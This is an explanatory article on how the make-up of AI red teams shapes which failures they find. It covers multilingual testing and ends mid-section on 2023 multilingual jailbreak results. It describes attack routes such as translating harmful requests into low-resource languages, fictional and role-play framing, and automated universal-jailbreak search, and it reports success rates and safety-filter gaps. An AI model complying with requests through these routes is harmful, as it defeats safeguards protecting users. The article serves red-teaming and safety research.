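# How the languages, cultures and backgrounds of red-teamers affect which attacks and harms are found

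## What red-teaming is and why the make-up of the team could matter

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output, so that its developers can record the failure and fix it. The testers may be employees, paid crowdworkers, invited specialists or volunteers, and programs do a growing share of the work. The people who take part in an exercise are its pool. A pool with a single language, culture or profession may miss failures that other people would have found, and the gap is easy to overlook because a test that misses failures gives much the same result as a test of a safe system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, makes the general point that a lack of identified risks does not show that the risks are low, and that the composition of the red team can change which risks a test covers.

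The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from there to cybersecurity, where red teams broke into their employers' information systems to simulate a theft or an attack on infrastructure. In both settings, people could agree fairly easily on what counted as a defeat. But a language model's failure is often a piece of text, and whether that text does harm can depend on who reads it.

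*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red-teaming exercise at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold short conversations with an AI assistant and get it to misbehave. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful. They collected 38,961 attacks, about 35% of which succeeded by the workers' own ratings.

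### Jailbreaks, success rates and coverage

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Some failures happen without one. For example, a chatbot can answer an innocent question with an insulting stereotype. An attack route is the way a tester reaches a failure, such as a language, a phrasing or a fictional framing. It is distinct from the resulting harm, and many routes can lead to the same harm. A model that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions may give them inside a story, or in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models) such as Khmer or Hausa.

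The most common way to score a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much this rate depends on the choice of harmful requests, on how many tries count as one attack, and on the "judge", the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Comparing rates from different set-ups can be like comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. If a Khmer-speaking team has a higher success rate than an English-speaking team, its members may be better testers, or they may have had easier requests or a more lenient judge.

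Coverage is the share of a system's distinct failures that an exercise finds. It can be low even when the success rate is high. A tester who repeats one working trick a thousand times has a success rate of 100% but has found only one failure. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did something similar, filling in the same template repeatedly with a word or a letter changed. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to pay that rewarded the number of tasks.

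Coverage, the share of a system's failures that a team finds, is the quantity that matters when considering the team's make-up. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a system's failures, though statisticians can estimate the missing part with some difficulty. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its coverage score as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which an exercise found at least one failure, and it measures unique failures separately. An exercise conducted entirely in English could find failures in all six categories.

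### Three ways to miss a failure

To find a failure, a tester must know how to write the input, think to try it, and recognize that the output is bad. A team whose members have similar languages, cultures and backgrounds can fail at any of these steps. The examples below are invented.

Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses to disclose another customer's balance when asked in English, but discloses it when asked in Khmer. Testers who don't speak Khmer can't write the question that exposes this, however ingenious they are. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most testing processes remain limited to English, so such gaps are probably common. They are also hard for one organisation to close alone, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, which covers the multilingual exercise that IMDA, a Singapore government agency, ran in late 2024.

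Suppose a chatbot writes death notices for a local newspaper and repeats the dead person's name in every line. In one of the communities the newspaper serves, mourners avoid repeating the name of someone who has recently died. An outsider testing the chatbot would try to draw out insults or false accusations, but would not think to test how it uses the name, because they do not know the norm.

Anthropic's data have a gap of this kind, though the missing knowledge was professional. The models had trained partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on their ability to write programs, even though any worker could have typed such a request. The researchers thought a pool with more domain experts might have produced some, and that the instructions could have mentioned the possibility. Their own colleagues, testing informally, found a class of role-play attacks that worked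 but was also absent from the released data. The workers made nearly 39,000 attempts, but that number overstates the size of the pool, because about 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks.

A tester might ask a chatbot for a joke about two neighbouring villages and get one that depends on a surname. People from the area would know that the surname marks a caste and that the joke calls its members unclean. A tester who didn't know this would see only a weak joke and record a pass, even though their prompt had produced a harmful response.

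Some direct evidence on this last step comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which annotators judged conversations where a tester had tried to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group. Annotators who belonged to the group found a violation in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30% but its table gives 39%, and the table also lists 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes when the two are counted separately. So the gap seems real, but it may be only a few percentage points. Members of the group objected more often than outsiders when the conversation alluded to the group indirectly or when the stereotype was flattering.

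Weidinger and colleagues also had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half, and found no significant difference in success. This counts against any simple claim that people are best at attacks that target their own group. However, the researchers told every tester which rule to break and which group to target, so the result doesn't show who would have thought of the harm unprompted.

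### A small model

Some arithmetic helps to show when the make-up of a team matters a great deal and when it hardly matters. Let p_i be the probability that tester i finds a particular failure, and assume that testers succeed or fail independently of each other. The team misses the failure only if every tester misses it, which happens with probability

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

If 100 testers, none of whom speaks Khmer, each independently have a 5% chance of finding a failure, the chance that they all miss it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the team finds it about 99.4% of the time. But if only Khmer speakers can reach the failure, each tester's chance is zero, and the team would never find it even with a thousand more testers who don't speak Khmer.

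Next, suppose Khmer speakers replace some of the 100, and each finds the Khmer-only failure with probability 0.3. As a worst case, suppose also that they never find the common failure.

| Khmer speakers among the 100 | Team finds the common failure | Team finds the Khmer-only failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 97% |

Replacing two testers lowers the chance of finding one failure by a tenth of a percentage point and raises the chance of finding the other by 51 points. The loss is so small because the hundredth similar tester was adding almost nothing.

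The trade is less favorable when the common failure is harder to find. If each ordinary tester finds it with probability 0.005, the full team of 100 finds it only 39% of the time, and giving up ten places reduces that to 36%. A developer with dozens of languages to cover would also run out of places to reassign.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that testers without Khmer have zero chance of finding the Khmer failure. Suppose instead that each of them finds it one time in a hundred, perhaps with a translation tool. A team of 100 such testers would then find it 63% of the time, which is more often than the two Khmer speakers would between them. A team of the two speakers and 98 such testers would find it 82% of the time, so recruiting the speakers would still be useful, but it would no longer be the only way to find the failure. Much of the dispute over the make-up of red teams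 is about whether probabilities like this one are zero, small or not small, and only experiments can settle that.

Assuming independence is also optimistic. Testers who have similar training and have read the same examples tend to try the same things, which makes a team less likely to find even the failures that every member could find. In the extreme case, all 100 testers either find the common failure together or miss it together, and the team finds it 5% of the time, as a single tester would, instead of 99.4%.

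The model comes from software testing. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used it to predict how many flaws in a computer interface a given number of people would find. If there are N flaws and one person has an average chance p of finding a given flaw, i people should find N(1 − (1 − p)^i) of them. The curve fitted their data well, and the average p across studies was 0.31. They noted that p in user tests depends on both the user running into the problem and the experimenter realising that this has happened.

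In one of their cases, three groups with different backgrounds evaluated the same telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. The fitted p was 0.21 for people with no specialist background, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for double specialists, who were expert in both usability and that kind of interface. The fitted curve levelled off at about 12 problems for the non-specialists and 16 for each of the specialist groups. On these figures, five non-specialists would find about 8 of the problems and five double specialists nearly all 16. Interface flaws in 1993 differ greatly from harmful chatbot output, and the model tends to underestimate totals. In this case, though, background affected how quickly evaluators found problems and, it seems, how many they could find at all.

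Using a single average p can give a badly wrong estimate when a team has no chance of finding some failures. For the common failure and the Khmer-only failure, the original 100 testers have an average probability of 0.025, so the formula predicts that they will find 92% of the two. In fact they find only the common failure, because none of them can find the Khmer-only one.

### Four kinds of difference

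"Diversity" covers several traits that can vary separately. A tester's languages determine which inputs they can write and which outputs they can read. Culture, meaning shared norms and references, has more to do with which harms testers think of and which ones they notice when reading. For example, testers from Lima and Madrid share a language but may disagree about what is insulting.

Red-teamers who share a language and a culture can still notice different harms if they belong to different demographic groups. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice as students or graduates of universities outside Seoul. A derogatory word, *jibangdae*, marks these universities as inferior, and their graduates also face prejudice in hiring and marriage. Kim and colleagues argue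 that outsiders, who in this case would be other Koreans, may overlook the prejudice because it passes for a fair judgement of merit. The participants drew on their own experience of discrimination to devise attacks. Because all 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, the study cannot show how much a team of Seoul graduates would have missed.

The range of professions on a team could matter too. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues point out that these experts came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the branch of technology companies that deals with abusive content. A group like that could come from 50 countries without including anyone who knows how a pharmacist would misread a dosage.

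In practice, recruiting for one of these differences often brings in the others. A developer that recruits nurses in Phnom Penh gets the Khmer language, Cambodian norms and medical training at once. If the nurses find new failures, the developer can't tell from that result which of the three was responsible. A Khmer translator who grew up in Paris might have found the same failures, or none of them.

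Whether a tester finds a failure also depends partly on the organisers' instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker fixed and changed only its instructions, using 45 versions of them and 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very exactly than when they fell in between, and explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer successes. The attackers were AI models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people. Still, a developer that hires Khmer speakers and gives them a new brief at the same time will not know which change accounts for any extra failures they find.

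## Recording who is on the red team, and the case against narrow recruitment

Estimating what a red team missed requires knowing who was on it. Anthropic's 2022 exercise, which collected 38,961 attacks, is better documented than many, but its records still have large gaps.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the other 17 through Upwork, where clients hire freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The researchers asked everyone to fill in a short demographic survey that used US census categories, and 115 people, a little over a third, did.

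| Among the 115 who answered | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 52% |
| White | 94 | 82% |
| Black or African American | 10 | 9% |
| Asian | 3 | 3% |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 1 | 1% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 19 | 17% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2 | 2% |
| College degree or higher | 74 | 64% |
| No disability | 106 | 92% |

The researchers wrote that the pool might not fully represent the US population. They reported that 79% were white, compared with a census estimate of 75.8%, and that 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9%. Their figures for the pool differ slightly from those in their own table. They did not comment on the single Hispanic respondent, although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. The form may explain some of that gap. The ethnicity answers add up to 115, so each person seems to have given only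 one, and a white Hispanic worker would have had to choose between the two.

The 209 people who didn't answer are a bigger problem. The pool could have been anywhere from 29% white, if none of them were white, to 94%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't rule out much in between. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 50 people who made about 80% of the attacks are among the 115 who answered, so the table could describe most of those 50 or hardly any of them.

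Even a complete survey would have missed much of what affects coverage. The published table does not list languages or occupations, and the researchers say they did not know their workers' expertise. Because they collected the data anonymously, they also could not check whether people from different groups tried different attacks or succeeded more often.

Matching the census is a reasonable aim for an opinion survey but an odd one for a red team, because a pool can match the national population closely and still have nobody who knows a particular language or custom. Suppose a group makes up one in a thousand of the US population. A random sample of 324 Americans would include no member of that group 72% of the time, and a random sample of 50 would include none 95% of the time. A red team that needs someone who reads Khmer has to recruit specifically for that skill.

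### LaMDA and DEF CON

Google's testers for LaMDA, an early chatbot model, came partly from its own staff. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) describe 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers who talked with the model, some of them with instructions to provoke unsafe replies. Some people returned for further sessions and are counted more than once. All were from the United States and were told to write in English. A separate pool of US workers judged the replies. In the paper's table of respondents, 56% were aged 25 to 34 and 91% had a college degree or higher, so they were younger and more educated than Anthropic's workers.

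Google's rules for LaMDA barred the model from demeaning anyone for traits including caste. Some people in the United States know about caste from experience, but a survey category such as "Asian" could not show whether any of the testers did.

Thoppilan and colleagues observed that most participants could find common problems but not rarer ones, and they wanted a more diverse set of people in future testing. This fits the previous section's arithmetic, in which extra testers of the same kind add little once a team has found the common failures. But the study had no more varied group for comparison, and Thoppilan and colleagues also thought that organisers should reward novelty. With that incentive, testers with the same backgrounds might have found some of the rarer problems too.

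A much larger and more mixed crowd took part in red teaming at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House post (Mislove, 2023), calls it the first public red-teaming event for language models. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), counts 2,244 participants and lists models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SeedAI, one of the three organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states, according to the slides of the *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Gillespie and colleagues mention security consultants, doctoral students in computer science, novices with no programming knowledge, and children among the attendees.

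None of these counts covers the participants' languages or most of their occupations. The organisers had also written the challenges in advance, including one in which participants had to get a model to claim a qualification such as being a licensed therapist. A mixed crowd that chooses from a fixed list of harms has less chance to bring up harms the organisers had not thought of.

The published success rates don't fill the gap. Participants submitted 2,702 attempts, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of those meant to produce faulty mathematics and 45% of those meant to produce legal misinformation. These rates cover only submitted attempts. Participants sent about 165,000 messages, or about 61 per submission, so the rates leave out most of what they tried. Comparing them with the 35% from Anthropic's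 exercise therefore wouldn't show that the DEF CON participants were better at red-teaming.

*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a change in format that year from widely accessible prompt challenges to a more procedural event that simulated a realistic model evaluation.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

Developers often publish a system card, which describes how they tested a new model. In its 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. About half as many outside experts had tested GPT-4 a year earlier. The GPT-4o testers worked in four phases from early March to late June, starting with a group of ten.

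Still, a count of languages spoken can suggest broader testing than took place. A hundred testers could reach 45 languages through a few people who speak many, and a tester who speaks Hausa may have tested only in English. To judge coverage, a reader would need to know how many attempts the testers made in each language and what they were looking for. A count of countries can mislead in the same way, since a hundred testers would represent 29 countries even if 72 of them came from the United States and one came from each of 28 others.

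OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card, for a 2026 model, reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, meaning inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. The same summary of safeguard testing describes the people involved only as expert humans and external testers who used "a diverse set of approaches". Ten engineers from one office could use diverse approaches, so this description doesn't establish that the testers themselves were diverse. However, the summary concentrates on severe misuse in biology and cybersecurity, where a developer may have good reasons to put technical skill first and to keep testers' identities private.

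*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's voice. This is a good argument for testing by outsiders, but it has little bearing on which outsiders a developer needs, because anybody who talked to the model for long enough could have noticed the imitation.

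Outside auditors find similar gaps for the wider workforce. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on how open they are, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives OpenAI zero for disclosing where its data workers are, how it pays them and what protections they have. The score is indirect evidence, because data workers produce and label training material, and red-teaming is only a small part of that work. To earn the point, a developer only has to disclose the workers' pay, their protections and any country where at least a quarter of them live, for each of its five largest sources of human-made data.

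Earlier accounts of red-teaming also lacked detail. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public cases, including GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the DEF CON event, and found no common standard for what to report. Organisers usually gave costs such as hourly pay for crowdworkers but not for experts, who seemed to get more time and computing power.

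### The researchers who build attack datasets

Many red-teaming exercises start from an existing set of harmful prompts, so the people who wrote those prompts are in effect part of every team that later uses them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries on three continents who build or reuse such datasets. Fifteen were doctoral students, and only three worked in industry.

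All 22 had a background in computer science. None reported working with anyone outside the field on red-teaming, although a few had on other projects, including one who worked with biologists on drug discovery. Some saw a need for such collaboration in red-teaming. One pointed out that only a professional could tell whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate, and thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some ideas than computer scientists are.

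The way the researchers found their interviewees largely explains the uniform training. They searched mainly on two websites where machine-learning researchers share data and code, identified 107 candidates and invited 76, beginning with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. That method would rarely find a nurse or a linguist. It explains less well why the interviewees had no collaborators from other fields, because a computer scientist who publishes a dataset is free to work with a nurse. Even so, a finding about 22 people can't be generalized to the whole field. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drew on a separate set of 26 interviews, whose participants included a red-teamer with expertise in both medicine and machine learning, and a researcher who had worked with psychologists on how different disciplines understand harm.

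Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe in most detail how one group's judgement spreads. A participant who was building a dataset about stigmas asked people and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another filled most of a dataset with illegal activities because these seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Participants who reused datasets generally kept the harm categories that came with them. One removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with the labels, but such challenges were rare. Another participant counted a dataset as representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. If such a list omits a harm, every dataset that follows the list will omit it too, but people can still describe each dataset as having full coverage.

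### The argument for a wider pool

Feffer and colleagues, Gillespie and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all criticise the way developers choose red-teamers. They differ in emphasis, but much of what they share fits into a short argument:

1. Somebody has to decide which outputs are harmful, and people with different experiences decide differently.
2. The people who decide now have a narrow range of backgrounds.
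3. People tend to overlook harms that they have never faced.
4. So harms to everyone else are likely to go untested.

In Anthropic's exercise, the researchers trained a scoring model on the workers' choices of the more harmful reply, then used it to make their chatbots safer. The safety training, like the test, therefore reflected what a few dozen very active workers considered harmful. Differences in law can also complicate these judgments. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees, who was working abroad, struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law at home was different.

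For some failures, however, it hardly matters who judges. Feffer and colleagues call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what the danger is, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if they agree, as with leaking private data or writing insecure code. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They think researchers put too much effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts and neglect outputs that are never acceptable. A developer who agreed could reasonably spend less on cultural breadth and more on security engineers.

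This reply works for judging outputs but not for finding them. The invented bank chatbot's disclosure of balances is a consentive failure, but it happens only in Khmer, so a team without Khmer speakers will probably miss it.

It is harder to tell whether today's pools are narrow. The US-only exercises of 2022 and the group of 22 researchers were narrow. But DEF CON was fairly open, OpenAI has recruited from 29 countries, and Gillespie and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether a lack of diversity among employees limits companies' internal red-teaming. It is clearer that developers publish too little for outsiders to check.

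The history of social media gives some support to the claim that people overlook unfamiliar harms. Gillespie and colleagues recount that many platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms that women, ethnic minorities and sexual minorities faced. Their paper is an essay, not an experiment, and moderators sort what users have already posted, while red-teamers have to invent attacks. In the STAR study, however, outsiders attacked about as successfully as members of the targeted group once they had instructions naming the rule and the group. A careful brief might therefore make up for part of what a narrow team lacks, though someone with the right knowledge would still have to write it.

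### Which differences to recruit for

A developer that wants to widen its pool of red-teamers could recruit by demographic category, but these categories are a poor guide to what people know. Singh and colleagues spoke to a community college student at the DEF CON event who came from a small town in India. A census-style form would have put this student in the same "Asian" category as someone from Seoul. The student asked a model about the town and got a generic answer. The failure was mild, but the student found it by using knowledge that hardly anyone else in the hall had.

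Feffer and colleagues say that people usually leave the word "diversity" ill-defined, and they suggest defining it by the risk in question. A team testing whether safeguards fail in low-resource languages needs speakers of those languages, and one testing for risks involving chemistry needs chemists. A developer would then start from a list of possible failures and ask who could find each one. But nobody can recruit for a risk that isn't yet on the list, and finding new risks is a large part of why developers hold open exercises. It seems sensible to fill most places by risk and keep some for people with no assigned risk.

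One recruit cannot represent a whole group. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that differences in individual experience make it hard to agree on a single measure of safety, and that norms vary between subcultures. In a hypothetical community where 40% of people would find a joke degrading, a lone tester from that community would let it pass 60% of the time. Three testers judging independently would all let it pass only 22% of the time. A team with one member from each of 20 communities can therefore be unreliable about every one of them, even though it looks very diverse.

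Some specialists object to wide recruitment altogether. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees complained that testing is not respected as a skill. This person argued that professional security testers have training, while developers now rely on people with no background in AI, and nobody asks why their results should count. The complaint has some force, because Anthropic's workers tried to get instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers could tell whether the answers were any good.

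Another interviewee, an expert in auditing algorithms, took nearly the opposite view. In computer security the threat comes from skilled hackers, but anyone can use a chatbot, so specialists may be less representative of the people who will run into its failures. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because testing whether a chatbot helps with making poison gas requires a chemist, while ordinary users are needed to find the problems they would run into themselves.

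Feffer and colleagues suggest mixing experts and crowdworkers, and they note that none of their six cases gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Crowdworkers in those cases spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and kept to harms that were easy to produce, while two of the other efforts ran for six or seven months. So expertise may not be the main reason experts explore a risk in more depth than a crowd does.

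### What the work costs the people who do it

A wider pool also spreads unpleasant work across more people. Red-teamers may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of having acted against one's ethical code. They worry that companies may rely unfairly on minority employees, and that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees said that companies often ask civil society workers to test these systems, especially those who deal with online gender-based violence.

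There is little direct research on how red-teaming affects people's health. Gillespie and colleagues rely mostly on evidence about content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their workers and gathered informal feedback, and found that they enjoyed the task and did not report significant negative emotions. But those workers could choose topics they could tolerate, and anyone who disliked the work could stop after one set. The result may not apply to someone whose job is to spend all day getting a model to produce abuse about their own community.

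Letting people choose their topics is kind, but it can reduce coverage. If everyone who has lived through a form of abuse declines to test for it, the team loses the people most likely to recognise it. An organiser could instead pay them to help write the brief, which would expose them to fewer harmful outputs. Payment matters because companies have sometimes rewarded outside experts with prestige or free use of their models instead of money.

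### Who can act on a finding

Recruiting the right person achieves little if nobody acts on what they find. Feffer and colleagues argue that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to release the model, while external teams may be more willing to recommend it but often can't enforce it. Red-teaming found problems in all six cases they studied, but none led to a decision not to release. The developers may have fixed the problems before release, but the organisers often gave too little detail for anyone to tell.

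Singh and colleagues note that public events let people test systems only after developers have built them, when the basic design choices are already made. They also found that confidentiality agreements can keep findings from the developer itself. Contracted red-teamers often chose not to raise a safety issue with the company that hired them, so that they could later write about it publicly without breaking the agreement. A developer could therefore recruit well and still not learn what its red-teamers found. Companies have reasons for confidentiality, since they are sharing unfinished products and publishing a working attack is dangerous. One interviewee proposed that governments and foundations pay some red-teamers, which would at least remove the financial conflict of interest.

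### What governments have asked for

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden issued an executive order that defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, most often by "dedicated 'red teams'", and told federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition did not specify who besides the developers should take part, or what resources they should have. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for much of this guidance, asked for public comments, many respondents wanted AI evaluations to include a range of viewpoints. Even companies with red-teaming experience asked for more concrete instructions. The next administration rescinded the order.

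Singh and colleagues summarise the European Union's AI Act, which the Council of the European Union adopted in May 2024, as requiring developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their adversarial testing measures. A developer can describe these measures at length without giving details such as the number of attempts its testers made in each language.

### What to disclose about a pool

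Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions for red-teaming reports. The questions cover why the organisers included or excluded people, how many team members were outsiders, how expertise was distributed, and what blind spots the team might have. The list below draws on those questions and on the gaps in the exercises above.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Where the organisers recruited, and their criteria for including people | A task marketplace, a company's staff and a hacker conference reach different people |
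| Languages in which people tested, with attempts in each | Speaking a language is not the same as testing in it |
| Countries of residence, relevant cultural knowledge and professions, as separate counts | One label can hide differences in what people know |
| How many people answered the demographic survey | Those who answered may differ from the rest |
| How the attempts divide among the testers | A few people may have made most of them |
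| Instructions, time, pay and access to the model | These affect findings as well as the testers' backgrounds do |
| Languages and harms that nobody tested | An absence of failures there means nothing |
| Confidentiality terms, and who decides on fixes | Testers may hold findings back, or lack the power to act on them |

Some of this information could expose the testers. In a small pool, a row for "nurse, speaks Khmer" identifies one person, who may have spent a week writing abusive prompts. Organisers can merge small categories before they publish, and they can give each tester a random code that links their background to their attacks without naming them. If Ganguli and colleagues had used such codes, they could at least have looked for differences in attacks by background among the 115 people who answered their survey.

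## Choosing which languages to test

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives these figures in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), its brief on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many safety tests use only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) cites an earlier review in which every public safety dataset included English and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese.

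Developers can't recruit testers for thousands of languages, so they have to choose which ones to test. A good choice depends on why a model that is safe in English might be unsafe in another language, and on how well anyone can measure the difference.

### Why safety may not carry over from English

A language model learns its languages from a large body of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that this training rarely extends beyond English and a handful of other high-resource languages. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in Zulu well enough to help with it, but not have learned to refuse it.

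Safeguards can fail at three points. The model may not detect that the Zulu request is harmful. It may detect the harm but still not refuse. If the developer relies on a separate filter, often a smaller model that checks requests and answers, that filter may not work in Zulu.

Researchers disagree about how well models recognise harmful requests in lower-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) concludes that models represent the harm internally but fail to act on it. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) finds that the internal representation gets worse in these languages once the test includes harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Both could be right, since a model might tell bomb-making from baking in Yoruba and still confuse killing a process with killing a person.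 More refusal training may be enough for a model that already recognises the harm, but a model that doesn't probably needs to learn the language better.

The evidence about filters is clearer. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested 17 filters, which are models that check the actions of AI agents, on requests in German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Error rates changed significantly in 39 of the 77 combinations of filter and language. One small filter, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic rather than English, and 4.5 points fewer when it was in French, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages. Other filters blocked harmless steps that they had allowed in English.

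Languages that a safety filter officially supports may still need testing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one filter, Qwen3Guard, reports coverage of 119 languages, but that the multilingual data behind such filters relies heavily on machine-translated English examples. A developer could instead translate everything into English and use an English filter. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen call this approach competitive but warn that translation can change the meaning, especially in dialects and code-mixed text.

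The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filter or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since a test of the product alone won't show which part failed.

### The 2023 results

Two papers from October 2023 established the problem, both using June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and sorted them by hand into answers that engaged with the request, refused it or were unclear.

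GPT-4 engaged with about 1% of the instructions in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. It engaged with no more than 15% in any of the eight languages with more text available.

The paper is best known for its 79% success rate, the share of instructions that worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The average for a single language was 35%. The 79% figure is a reasonable measure of the danger from a determined attacker, who can try all four languages, but comparing it with the 1% for English means comparing four attempts with one.

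The combined success rate also shows that many instructions that failed in one language succeeded in another. If success in each language had been independent of the others, 84% of the instructions would have succeeded in at least one of the four. If the languages had all exposed the same weaknesses, the total would have been 53%, the rate for Zulu alone. The actual rate was close to 84%. A team that tested only Zulu would have missed about a third of the instructions that succeeded in at least one language.

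*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with 15 harmful prompts in 30 languages. It classed languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers averaged about 11% in the high-resource languages and 55% in the low-resource ones.

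They then built a larger test, MultiJail, from 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. American crowdworkers wrote 300 of these prompts during Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise, so the test mostly reflects what they thought to try, in all ten languages.

| Unsafe answers to MultiJail prompts | English | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
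|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

These rates come from plain requests. When Deng and colleagues added a well-known jailbreak, written in English, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 28% of the English prompts and 41% of those in other languages. This is a much smaller relative difference than for the plain requests.

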